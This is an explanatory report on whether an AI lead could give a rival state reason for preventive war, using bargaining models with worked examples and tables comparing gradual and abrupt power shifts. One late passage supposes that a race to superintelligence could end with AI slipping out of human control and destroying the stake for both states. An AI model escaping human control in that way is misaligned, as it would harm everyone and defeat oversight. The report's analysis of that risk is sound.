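# When an AI lead gives a rival reason to attack: gradual and abrupt advantage compared

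## What is the trailing power's dilemma?

A state that is falling behind a rival can accept the rival's growing strength or fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. Political scientists call fighting for that reason preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the idea that shifts in power cause wars back to the Greek historian Thucydides. For at least a decade, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied this idea to states competing to build the most capable AI systems. They worry that the leading state could gain enough economic and military power to dictate to everyone else, and that a rival who saw this coming would attack before it happened.

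In this report, the leading power is the state ahead in AI, and the trailing power is the rival that expects its relative position to worsen. The trailing power's dilemma is that both its options are bad. If it accepts the lead, it may permanently lose the ability to refuse the leading power's demands. If it attacks, it starts a war now, perhaps a nuclear one, to avoid a loss that may never come. Bismarck thought preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death", a remark political scientist Jack Levy quotes in *Preventive War*.

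How bad accepting a rival's lead looks depends on what AI can become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Some researchers expect AI to move quickly from one to the other through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the work of improving AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. The leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. This would be hard because nuclear powers deter each other through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, and the leader would have to destroy or get around that ability. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney guesses that a state that built superintelligence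 alone would more likely than not succeed, whether by outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons or undermining its rivals' nuclear forces. Others think nuclear deterrents would survive.

### Two stories about the same two states

Take two nuclear-armed states of equal strength. If they fought today, the leading power would win with probability 0.50. (All the numbers here are invented.)

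In the gradual scenario, the leading power's AI makes its factories a little more productive each year and its drones a little harder to jam. Its chance of winning a war rises to 0.52 after one year and 0.54 after two. The trailing power can respond to a two-point loss by copying the techniques, hiring engineers, building more missiles, finding an ally, or giving way on a minor dispute. War would harm it far more than one year's decline, and this is true every year. After ten years the leader's chance has reached 0.70, which is a large loss for the trailing power, but at no point did it have good reason to attack.

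In the abrupt story, the trailing power's intelligence service reports in March that the leader's AI systems have taken over most of the work of improving themselves. Its analysts expect that by September the leader will be able to track all of the trailing power's missile submarines and shut down its command networks. The leader's chance of winning is still 0.50 in March but will be 0.95 in September. The trailing power can't build a matching system in six months, and after September the leader can stop anything it tries to build. The trailing power therefore knows roughly when an attack will no longer be able to work.

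The power shift, written Δ (delta), is the change over time in the probability that the leading power would win a war. A gradual advantage grows in small steps, with time between them for the rival to respond. In the gradual story, Δ is 0.02 a year. An abrupt advantage jumps so far in one step that the rival cannot respond afterwards. In the abrupt story, Δ is 0.45 within six months. The time to respond matters as much as the size of the step. Levy argues that a rapid shift leaves a declining state less time to build up its own power, gain allies or come to terms with its rival, which makes force more likely. He adds that leaders who cannot tell how far a shift will go use its speed as a clue.

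The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, that when the United States invented the stealth bomber, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it invented nuclear weapons, they had only ordinary bombs, because there is no slightly worse nuclear weapon that destroys half a city. He thought AI would be like the stealth bomber unless there was an extremely fast intelligence explosion.

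A gradual shift is not obviously safe, though. Small steps add up, and Levy counts gradual shifts as well as sudden jumps among the things that have led states to preventive war. Whether a given shift is worth fighting over depends on two more quantities. The cost of war, d, is the fraction of what is in dispute that fighting destroys. If two states contest a province and a war would ruin a third of its value, d is about 0.33; between nuclear powers it could come close to 1. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, from 0 to 1. A government with a δ of 0.9 counts a loss next year as nine-tenths of the same loss today. A government with a δ near zero would hardly fight to prevent future losses. Bargaining theory combines Δ, d and δ into an exact condition for war.

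War destroys things that both sides want, so they ought to prefer a deal. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the blog Strange Cities, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why they may not get one. Suppose one state is about to build a superweapon. Its rival would make concessions in return for a promise never to use it, and both would be better off than after a war. But once the weapon exists, the rival might have no way to enforce the promise. This is a commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit the power it will have later. States mostly keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again, and a cheated state can retaliate. In the abrupt story, the trailing power loses its means of retaliation in September, which is when the promise would start to matter.

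### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to attack. In the abrupt story, the leader has no plans to attack in the spring, so if the trailing power bombs its data centres in April, the attack is preventive. If the trailing power instead sees crews arming the leader's bombers and hits the airfields, the attack is preemptive. Levy describes the two states of mind as nearly opposite. Preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want a war soon because they fear a worse one later. The leader can calm a preemptor by standing its forces down, but that would not reassure a rival that fears the leader's research programme.

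Writers on AI often use "preemption" for both preemptive and preventive attacks. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which the United States is hopelessly behind China and considers an ultimatum backed by "a preemptive nuclear strike". The danger is China's coming dominance, so the strike would be preventive. In a real crisis, a preventive motive could easily produce a preemptive one, since a leading state that sees its rival preparing a preventive attack has a reason to strike first. Levy notes that historians have mostly neglected how the rising state sees its situation, including whether it considers striking first.

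Preventive force also ranges from a limited strike, which might destroy a few buildings, to general war, which is unlimited war between nuclear powers. A limited strike can grow into general war if the target hits back. Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for open military force, so he lists covert action among the alternatives to it, alongside arms building and alliances. A cyberattack that sabotages the training of a new AI model would fall outside his definition, even though it would serve the same purpose.

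In the theory's terms, the leading power is the rising state and the trailing power is the declining state. A declining state need not be weak, or even shrinking. In 1914, German military leaders were confident that for years to come they could win a war against Russia alone, but they feared fighting Russia and France together in 1917. A trailing power in AI might likewise have the stronger army today and expect to lose that edge. It might also be the weaker side already, which makes attacking look worse because its chances are poor even now. Levy uses this reasoning to explain why weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is increasing, though he treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. So a trailing power that still matches its rival in ordinary military strength has more reason to fight than one that fell behind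 long ago.

The leading power may also want to strike, to keep its monopoly. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some prominent people wanted it to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build their own. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* counts the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who at times supported the idea. The mathematician John von Neumann was keener. Cotton-Barratt sees an AI version of this: if new technology came to favour attackers over defenders, a state clearly in the lead might strike a rival to stop it developing anything destructive. Strictly speaking, this is also preventive logic, because the leader fears decline. But the leader would be protecting an advantage, while the trailing power would be trying to escape subjection. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about what a trailing power would do.

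### Who the two states are

In today's debate, the leader and the trailing power are the United States and China, both nuclear-armed, with China roughly four to nine months behind. In May 2026 a US government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate of six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI and suggested that tighter chip controls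 could widen the gap to nine. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. On one benchmark in the autumn, the best Chinese model scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's, a gap of about 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. All these comparisons are of released models, and a militarily important lead might be in systems that outsiders have never tested.

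The length of a lead in months is weak evidence of whether the leader's advantage is gradual or abrupt. An eight-month lead is a nuisance to the trailing power if the leader gains two points a year, but fatal if the leader gains forty-five points in six months. Either the United States or China could be the trailing power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, ask readers to imagine Beijing on the verge of superintelligence and Washington deciding how to respond. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

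### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted transitions to superintelligence into fast ones, which take minutes to days, moderate ones, which take months or years, and slow ones, which take decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate transition more likely than a slow one. The economist Robin Hanson, discussing the book on Overcoming Bias, singles out its premise that competing projects tend to run years apart, as national weapons programmes have. A transition counts as abrupt in this sense if it takes less time than that gap, because the first project then finishes before the second one starts and may gain a decisive strategic advantage.

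After the release of ChatGPT, this cluster of ideas became popular in Washington, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Policymakers concluded that the United States had to get there first. In a 2024 essay, Cotton-Barratt considered what the side about to lose might do in the meantime. He reasoned that a state far enough ahead could take control of the world without fear of retaliation, so the state behind "might think they had no better option than starting a war" before that point. He called this fundamental instability, a situation with no peaceful outcome that everyone has an interest in maintaining. He distinguished it from failure to navigate, where a peaceful outcome exists but leaders miss it through error, mistrust or pride. He acknowledged that he could say little about the odds. Taking the broadest view, he thought AI might be as likely to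 cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to multiply it by ten. This still alarmed him, because the present risk is low and a large increase would do far more harm than a large decrease would do good.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, he wrote that if everyone can see that America will reach superintelligence three months before China, China may have to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic. He wondered whether it might strike American data centres. He also thought a deal on a joint international project might be possible, but left readers to judge how likely that was.

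Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are more doubtful that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and it is hard to picture a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Yet they think either state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

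## Why can a sudden shift in power make attack rational?

A government might attack a rival's AI programme out of panic or miscalculation, but it is harder to explain why it would attack after weighing everything correctly. If both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. He found two good answers. States hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and they face commitment problems, meaning that they can't credibly promise to keep a deal. Delaney argues that both problems, especially commitment, would raise the risk of war as one state approached superintelligence.

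In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off. Unequal players can also gain from a deal. If one has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth $70 to that player and −$10 to the other, so both would do better if the stronger player took $80 and the weaker $20.

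Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes the same point using d, the fraction of the stake that war destroys. The whole stake is worth 1, and p is the leading power's present chance of winning. The winner takes whatever survives, so war is worth p(1 − d) to the leading power and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the trailing power. These add up to 1 − d, so peace saves d, which the two sides can share. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side can expect 0.4 from war, and any split that gives the leading power between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good as war for both.

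Supremacy in AI may look like a prize that two states cannot split. Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can add money or concessions on other issues; the United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds they would have in a war, and the winner would get the prize undamaged. But the loser would have no reason to hand the prize over.

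### A promise the leading power cannot keep

Fearon thought the usual argument for preventive war was incomplete, because a state that is growing stronger should be willing to make concessions to its rival to keep the peace. The commitment problem explains why such a bargain can fail.

Suppose the stake yields a value of 1 every year, and the two states agree to split it equally and permanently. Each gets 0.5 a year, against 0.4 from a war today. Next year, however, the leading power's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9. War will then be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year to it, so it will no longer settle for 0.5. War will be worth only 0.08 a year to the trailing power, which will have to accept worse terms. Both governments can foresee this when they sign the deal.

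The trailing power can have reason to attack even if the leading power is neither greedy nor dishonest and no invasion is expected. In Fearon's words, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, which feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have preferred promising restraint to being attacked, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria-Hungary could not have resisted if a stronger Russia broke it. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and the fear made them more willing to risk that it would not.

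The trailing power has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, the leading power would gain nothing by demanding more, and the trailing power would have no need to fight now. But fighting next year would be worth only 0.08 to the trailing power, so the leading power would not believe the threat.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why the usual penalties for breaking a promise might not deter a United States with a large AI lead. A penalty that looks heavy today could be trivial compared with what the country would gain by exploiting its lead, especially if AI had made it far richer. They add that the country's intentions could change, though Fearon's argument does not require this. Officials who sincerely promise restraint may leave office, or find domination more tempting once it is possible.

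### The condition for war, step by step

Powell's model shows how large a shift has to be before no deal can prevent war. In the simplest case, power shifts once, so the leading power would win a war with probability p this year and p + Δ in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, a stake that yields 1 every year is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 20 if δ is 0.95.

1. If the trailing power fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p and keeps what survives. This is worth (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).
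2. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, which is worth 1.
3. From next year, the leading power can expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year from war and will accept nothing less. The trailing power can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year. Seen from today, that is worth δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).
4. The trailing power fights if the value in step 1 exceeds the values in steps 2 and 3 combined.

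Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the condition for war:

(1 − p)(1 − d) + δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1

These steps make waiting look as attractive as possible. The leading power hands over everything this year and later takes only what it could get by fighting. If the trailing power still prefers war, nothing the leading power can credibly offer will change its mind.

If p = 0.5, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, fighting now is worth 0.4 a year to the trailing power, or 8 in total. If the shift is 0.4, waiting gives it 1 this year and 0.28 a year afterwards, a total of 6.32, so it attacks. The left side of the formula is 0.4 + 0.684 = 1.084, which is more than 1. If the shift is only 0.2, the trailing power keeps 0.44 a year after the first year. Waiting is then worth 9.36, so it does not attack, and the left side of the formula is 0.932, which is less than 1. With these values, the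 trailing power attacks if the shift is larger than about 0.29.

A less patient government would care more about receiving the whole stake this year. With the shift of 0.4, it would attack only if its δ were above about 0.83. For a very patient government, with δ close to 1, a single good year hardly counts and the condition reduces to:

Δ > d/(1 − d)

Powell explains this by comparing the shift in power with what peace saves. The shift adds Δ(1 − d) to what the leading power can get by fighting, while avoiding war saves d. In the example, d is 0.2. A shift of 0.4 adds 0.32, which is more than peace saves. A shift of 0.2 adds only 0.16, so a deal is still possible.

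### How costly can the war be?

The table gives the smallest shift in power that guarantees war between very patient states. It also shows how strong the leading power can already be before a shift that large becomes impossible, because its chance of winning cannot exceed 100%.

| Fraction of the stake that war destroys (d) | Shift must exceed (Δ) | Leading power's present chance must be below |
|---|---|---|
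| 0.1 | about 0.11 | about 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.33 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | impossible |

If war destroys half of what is at stake, no shift in power can justify war in this model. Even a leading power that was certain to win would get only half the stake by fighting, so it would accept half in peace. The trailing power would keep the other half, which is the most it could get by winning a war today. If war destroyed nine-tenths of the stake, the required shift would be 9, but the largest possible shift is 1.

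In the earlier abrupt scenario, where power shifts by 0.45, a very patient trailing power would attack if it expected war to destroy less than about 31% of the stake. A single yearly shift of 0.02 would give it reason to attack only if it expected war to destroy less than 2%, though small shifts can add up over many years.

The model also supports Levy's point that weaker states have less reason to attack, since a state that is already far behind has little left to lose. If the leading power would win today with probability 0.8, its chance can rise by at most 0.2, and attacking makes sense for the trailing power only if war would destroy less than a sixth of the stake. If the two sides are evenly matched, the limit is a third. If the trailing power still has stronger forces and would win today with probability 0.8, the limit is about 44%.

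### Who sets the terms after the shift?

These results depend on a bargaining assumption that may not suit AI. In Powell's model, the declining state (here, the one trailing in AI) makes the offers, and the rising state either accepts or fights. The trailing state can therefore offer just enough to prevent war and keep all the gains from avoiding it, even after it has become much weaker.

If the leading power sets the terms instead, it will leave the trailing power only what that state could get by fighting. In the example with a shift of 0.2, the trailing power keeps 0.24 a year instead of 0.44. Waiting is then worth 5.56 rather than 9.36, and since fighting is worth 8, the trailing power attacks. The tipping point falls from 0.29 to about 0.04. Even if war destroys half the stake, a shift of about 0.08 is enough to make attack rational.

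Fearon's original model gives the rising state this power to make demands and treats war as causing a one-time loss, which matters less and less to a patient state as the years go by. So in his model, a patient enough state would fight over almost any shift. Powell thought it more natural for war to destroy a fraction of the stake permanently. But his appendix on disputes over territory that itself brings military power shows that even then, a jump of any size can lead to war if the rising state holds all the bargaining power.

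Powell's threshold is therefore the point beyond which war is certain. Below it, peace depends on how well the trailing power can still bargain. This seriously limits the threshold's usefulness for AI, because a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would presumably dictate terms. The destructiveness of war still matters, though. If war destroyed nine-tenths of the stake, fighting in the example would be worth no more to the trailing power than holding the whole stake for one year. It would then have no reason to attack, provided the leading power handed over the whole stake for that year.

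### Striking first

A state can also have a reason to attack when neither side is growing stronger. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. There is no sheriff to stop them, and repeated dealings don't remove the temptation, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

Powell uses f for the amount that striking first adds to a state's chance of winning. The leading power wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if its rival attacks, so the whole difference between striking first and being struck is 2f. To keep the peace, a deal must give each side at least what it could get by striking first. That is (p + f)(1 − d) for the leading power and (1 − p + f)(1 − d) for the trailing power. The two amounts add up to more than the whole stake if:

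2f(1 − d) > d

This is the patient-state condition with 2f in place of Δ. With equal strength and d = 0.2, suppose that striking first raises either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. Each side then demands at least 0.52, so no division satisfies both. If striking first raises the chance only to 0.6, each side demands at least 0.48, and a deal is possible only if the leading power's share is between 0.48 and 0.52. Without a first-strike advantage, any share from 0.4 to 0.6 would work.

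In a preventive war, technology or economic growth shifts the balance of power, and only the declining state wants to fight early. When there is a first-strike advantage, a state weakens itself by continuing to negotiate, because it gives its rival the chance to strike first. Both sides face this pressure for as long as the weapons that create the advantage exist.

Fearon doubted that this logic often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of moving first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages leave less room for agreement and so make other disputes harder to settle. He also noted that technology can favour the attacker in a different way, by making both total victory and total defeat more likely. This might make states that care most about survival more cautious.

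AI could create both kinds of pressure. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. If the leading power were about to gain that ability, the trailing power would expect to become weaker and would have a reason to use its missiles before it lost them. Rendall and colleagues add that even groundless fears of this kind could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

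### Does AI fit the model?

Powell later questioned how often such large shifts occur. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he points out that the model treats the shift as imposed on the two states from outside. But states partly choose how strong to be, and one that expects to lose ground can spend more on weapons. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. He warns that this evidence may not apply in places with weak institutions. In a legislature, winning one more seat can turn a minority into a majority, so a small change in votes can produce a large change in power. Whether AI has a comparable threshold is disputed.

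Catching up is also expensive. In his 2006 article, Powell shows that the expense can become a reason for war. If war would destroy a fifth of two patient states' combined resources, but deterring each other costs them more than a fifth every year, at least one of them would do better to fight. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An endless AI arms race could create the same problem even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

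Concessions can shift power too. Fearon found that states can avoid war over territory that brings military strength as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. A mountain pass is more dangerous because giving it up changes the balance all at once. Taiwan might be a similar case for AI. Rendall and colleagues note that it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a deal over the island could also affect who leads in AI.

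The model assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker, which Powell shows can be misleading. Suppose a ruling faction has an even chance of keeping power if it makes a deal, but is sure to keep power if it wins a war. Whoever is out of power gets nothing. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the faction will reject any deal that gives its country less than 0.8 of the stake, while the other state will concede at most 0.6. They fight, even though neither country is growing stronger and a deal would have been better for both countries.

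American companies, not the government, are building the most capable AI systems in the United States, but Patell and Guest argue that rivals may not see much difference between the two. Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power. A rival might therefore hold Washington responsible for research that Washington doesn't control, which would make a government's promise of restraint even harder to believe.

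Another assumption is that both sides know their chances of winning, the size of the shift in power and the losses war would bring. This is doubtful for AI, which Rendall and colleagues describe as much harder to count than planes or missiles. Powell left uncertainty out on purpose, because states sometimes fight after learning more about each other. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer that it could not satisfy Hitler. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could also raise the risk of war if it revealed that a large shift was coming.

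In the model, a state's worst outcome is losing everything in dispute, which is worth zero. Patell and Guest consider a worse outcome, which they call trampling, in which the United States could use its AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Suppose the trailing power values trampling at −1 and a war today would destroy half the stake. If it has even odds of winning the remaining half or being trampled, war is worth −0.25, so attacking is better when trampling is otherwise certain. But a nuclear war could be worse than trampling. If it were worth −2 whoever won, the trailing power would do better to submit.

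Powell also assumes that war will be as destructive after the shift as before it. A leader with decisive AI might be able to disarm its rival with little destruction. Suppose a war today would destroy half the stake, but a war after the leader's chance of winning had risen from 0.5 to 0.95 would destroy only a tenth. Even if the trailing power could still make the offers, waiting would be worth about 3.8 to it and attacking now 5. The rule that no shift can justify a war this destructive would no longer hold.

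Fearon argues in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, the leading power could not count on winning a nuclear war with acceptable losses, and the strongest reason for a preventive attack would disappear. His own theory implies that a large enough shift in power could cause war, so the dispute is mostly about what AI can do to nuclear forces.

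The model also assumes that peace leaves the stake intact. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could end with humans losing control to AI, and that both states would then lose everything. This risk could make attack rational even when the shift in power is too small to do so on its own. In the earlier example with a shift of 0.2, the trailing power preferred to wait as long as it could still make the offers. With this risk added, it would prefer to attack if it thought there was more than about a one-in-six chance that the leader's AI would destroy the whole stake next year. That holds only if attacking would remove the danger, which it would not if the winner then built the same kind of AI.

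## Does a gradual advantage remove the reason to attack?

If the leader's advantage grows by two points a year, the trailing power never loses enough in any one year to justify a war. But it can foresee that each concession will strengthen the leader, which will then demand more the next year, so perhaps it should refuse the first demand and fight. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem and found that the two states never go to war if each small concession shifts power only slightly.

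### Why small concessions can keep the peace

In the model, two states share a territory. Each year the leading power proposes a new border, and the trailing power either accepts it or fights. The leading power's chance of winning depends on how much land it held the year before, so land it gains now makes it stronger next year. A war eliminates the loser, and both sides suffer a one-time loss.

Suppose the whole territory yields 1 a year and δ is 0.95, so holding all of it forever is worth 20. War reduces each side's payoff by 4, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land. If they start with half each, fighting is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 to the trailing power. Now the leading power demands 1% of the territory. If the trailing power agrees, it gets 0.49 this year, and next year fighting will be worth 0.49 × 20 − 4 = 5.8, or 5.51 discounted to today. The total is 6, the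 same as fighting now, so it gives way. A demand for 2% would leave it with a total of 5.8, so it would fight.

Because power changes smoothly with land, the leading power can always find a demand small enough for its rival to accept. It prefers making that demand to going to war, where it would lose more than it gained. The following year it takes another 1%. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term he takes from Thomas Schelling. The more patient the trailing power is, the smaller each demand has to be, because a patient state cares more about how each concession will weaken it later. If δ were 0.99 and war still cost 4, the leading power could take only 0.04% of the territory at a time.

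### When one concession changes everything

Suppose instead that the leading power holds half the land but has the better army, and would win a war with probability 0.75. Fighting is worth 11 to it and keeping only its half is worth 10, so it will attack unless it gets more. Fighting is worth only 1 to the trailing power, so it would give up some land to avoid war. But the border runs along a river, and even a small foothold on the far bank would raise the leading power's chance of winning to 0.8. Fighting would then be worth nothing to the trailing power, and the leading power could demand everything. Conceding the foothold would give the trailing power one more year, worth at most 0.5. Fighting now is worth 1, so it fights.

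A permanent 60–40 split would be worth 12 to the leading power and 8 to its rival, which is better for both than the 11 and 1 they can expect from war. They can't agree on it because the leading power can't commit to stopping at 60 percent.

The river alone would not have caused this war. The border would have stayed where it was if the leading power had been content with its half, and the trailing power would have given up without a fight if its rival had been overwhelmingly stronger. Fearon therefore finds the danger greatest when power is moderately out of balance.

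The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on whether the damage from war is permanent. In Fearon's version, war brings only a one-time loss, and a patient enough state will fight over a jump of any size. Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the stake. If the state losing ground makes the offers, the jump must then reach d/(1 − d) to make war certain. For a war that destroys a fifth of the stake, that is 25 percentage points. Powell thought jumps this large were less plausible than the small ones that rivers and mountain ranges might produce.

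A small jump makes war certain only if war would destroy little of the stake. For a jump of 6 points, it would have to destroy less than about 6%. This threshold is hard to check against history because records of past shifts in power show what happened rather than what governments expected. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as the main obstacle to testing the theory statistically, since leaders fight over the shift they foresee.

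Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, because the players know how far power will shift, but they support the theory only weakly. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), pairs of players bargained over two equal prizes, one after the other. In each round the rising player made an offer, and the declining player could accept it or fight for both prizes, with a much better chance of winning in the first round than in the second. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. But theory predicts certain war above a threshold and certain peace below it, and the actual difference was much less sharp. Keeping the shift below the threshold therefore seems to make war less likely without guaranteeing peace.

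### Small steps that come quickly

A more basic problem with applying Fearon's result to AI is that an AI leader doesn't need its rival's consent. In Fearon's model, the trailing power has to accept each transfer of land, so the leading power keeps its demands small. The pace of an AI leader's laboratories doesn't depend on what the rival will accept or how patient it is. AI progress could therefore be smooth and still much faster than the transfers in Fearon's model.

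*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) studies shifts that last any number of periods. Powell's condition for a single shift compares fighting now with the position one period later, whereas the declining state in Krainin's model considers its rival's whole future. Here p₀ is the leading power's chance of winning now, and pₖ is its chance after k periods.

The derivation follows Powell's, except that the trailing power can now hold the whole stake for k periods instead of one. That is worth (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Afterwards it can keep at most what the stronger leading power could not get by fighting, which is worth δᵏ[1 − pₖ(1 − d)]/(1 − δ) today. The trailing power attacks if fighting now is worth more than these two amounts together, which is the case when:

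(1 − p₀)(1 − d) + δᵏpₖ(1 − d) > 1

If this holds for any k at all, war is certain. With k = 1 it is the same as Powell's condition.

In the earlier example, the leading power's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9, war destroys a fifth of the stake and δ is 0.95. When the rise happened in one yearly step, the left side was 1.084 and the trailing power attacked. If the rise instead takes ten yearly steps of four percentage points, the leader's full strength is ten years away and counts for 60% as much. The left side is then 0.4 + 0.431 = 0.831, so the condition for attack fails, as it does for every shorter horizon.

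If there are still ten steps but each is much shorter, so that δ is 0.99 per step, the left side is 0.4 + 0.651 = 1.051, and the trailing power again attacks. For a government with a yearly δ of 0.95, each step would last about ten weeks and the whole rise about two years. Together the steps are large enough to give the trailing power a reason to attack, although each is far smaller than Powell's condition requires.

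So small steps preserve peace only if they also happen slowly. The table shows how quickly the leading power's chance has to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 for war to be certain, regardless of the number of steps.

| Fraction of the stake that war destroys (d) | Yearly δ of 0.90 | Yearly δ of 0.95 | Yearly δ of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | within 3.7 years | within 7.5 years | within 39 years |
| 0.2 | within 1.7 years | within 3.6 years | within 18 years |
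| 0.25 | within 9 months | within 1.5 years | within 7.7 years |
| 0.29 or more | never | never | never |

A government that plans decades ahead has reason to fight over a rival's rise that a government focused on the next election would ignore. Abbink and colleagues report that in an earlier laboratory experiment by Tingley (2011), players fought more preventive wars when the future counted for more.

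For a very patient government, the condition reduces to pₖ − p₀ > d/(1 − d). This is Powell's threshold applied to the total shift instead of a single year's. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the threshold is 25 points. The report's opening example, a rise of two points a year, stopped after ten years at 0.70, a total shift of only 20 points. If the rise continued for another ten years, to 0.90, the left side of the full condition would be 0.658 for a government with a δ of 0.95 and 0.989 for one with a δ of 0.99, both below the 1 needed for war. With a δ of 0.995 it would be 1.051, and even this slow rise would lead to war.

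### Why a quiet decade proves little

Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. Suppose everyone expects the leading power's chance to stay at 0.5 for ten years and then climb to 0.9 by year twelve. With d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the left side is 0.789 at first, so the trailing power has no reason to give up years of peace. By year nine the left side has reached 1.017, and the trailing power attacks, a year before the leader's chance starts to rise. A long peace during a rival's rise is therefore weak evidence that the rise is safe.

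Krainin presents this as a link between bargaining theory and power transition theory, an older school that blames major wars on slow changes in the ranking of states. *Lost in transition*, a critique of power transition theory, finds that one great power has rarely overtaken another, and seldom because of different rates of economic growth, and that most such transitions were peaceful. War more often caused a transition than resulted from one. This counts against the idea that slow decline usually ends in war. It is weaker evidence against Krainin's mechanism, because a successful preventive war stops the rising state from overtaking its rival, which leaves no transition to count.

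Krainin's condition is sufficient but not necessary for war. It assumes that the leading power hands over the entire stake for k periods, which no real government would do. Suppose instead that the leading power makes the offers and afterwards gives its rival only what it could get by fighting. In the two-points-a-year story, with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the leader would have to give the trailing power about 70% of the stake in the first year to prevent an attack, even though the two are equally strong. With four points a year, it would have to give slightly more than the whole stake, which is impossible. The ten-year rise that seemed safe at 0.831 would then lead to war.

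So gradual progress prevents an attack only if the leader makes concessions to its rival, and these must be largest while the two sides are still close to equal. A leader that doesn't yet feel dominant may see no reason to concede so much.

### What the trailing power can do with the time

The calculations so far treat the leader's rise as fixed. But a trailing power with ten years to respond can try to change it, and it doesn't have to catch up. If the two sides start even and war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the leader's rise can't make war certain as long as the trailing power can keep the leader's eventual chance of winning at or below 0.75.

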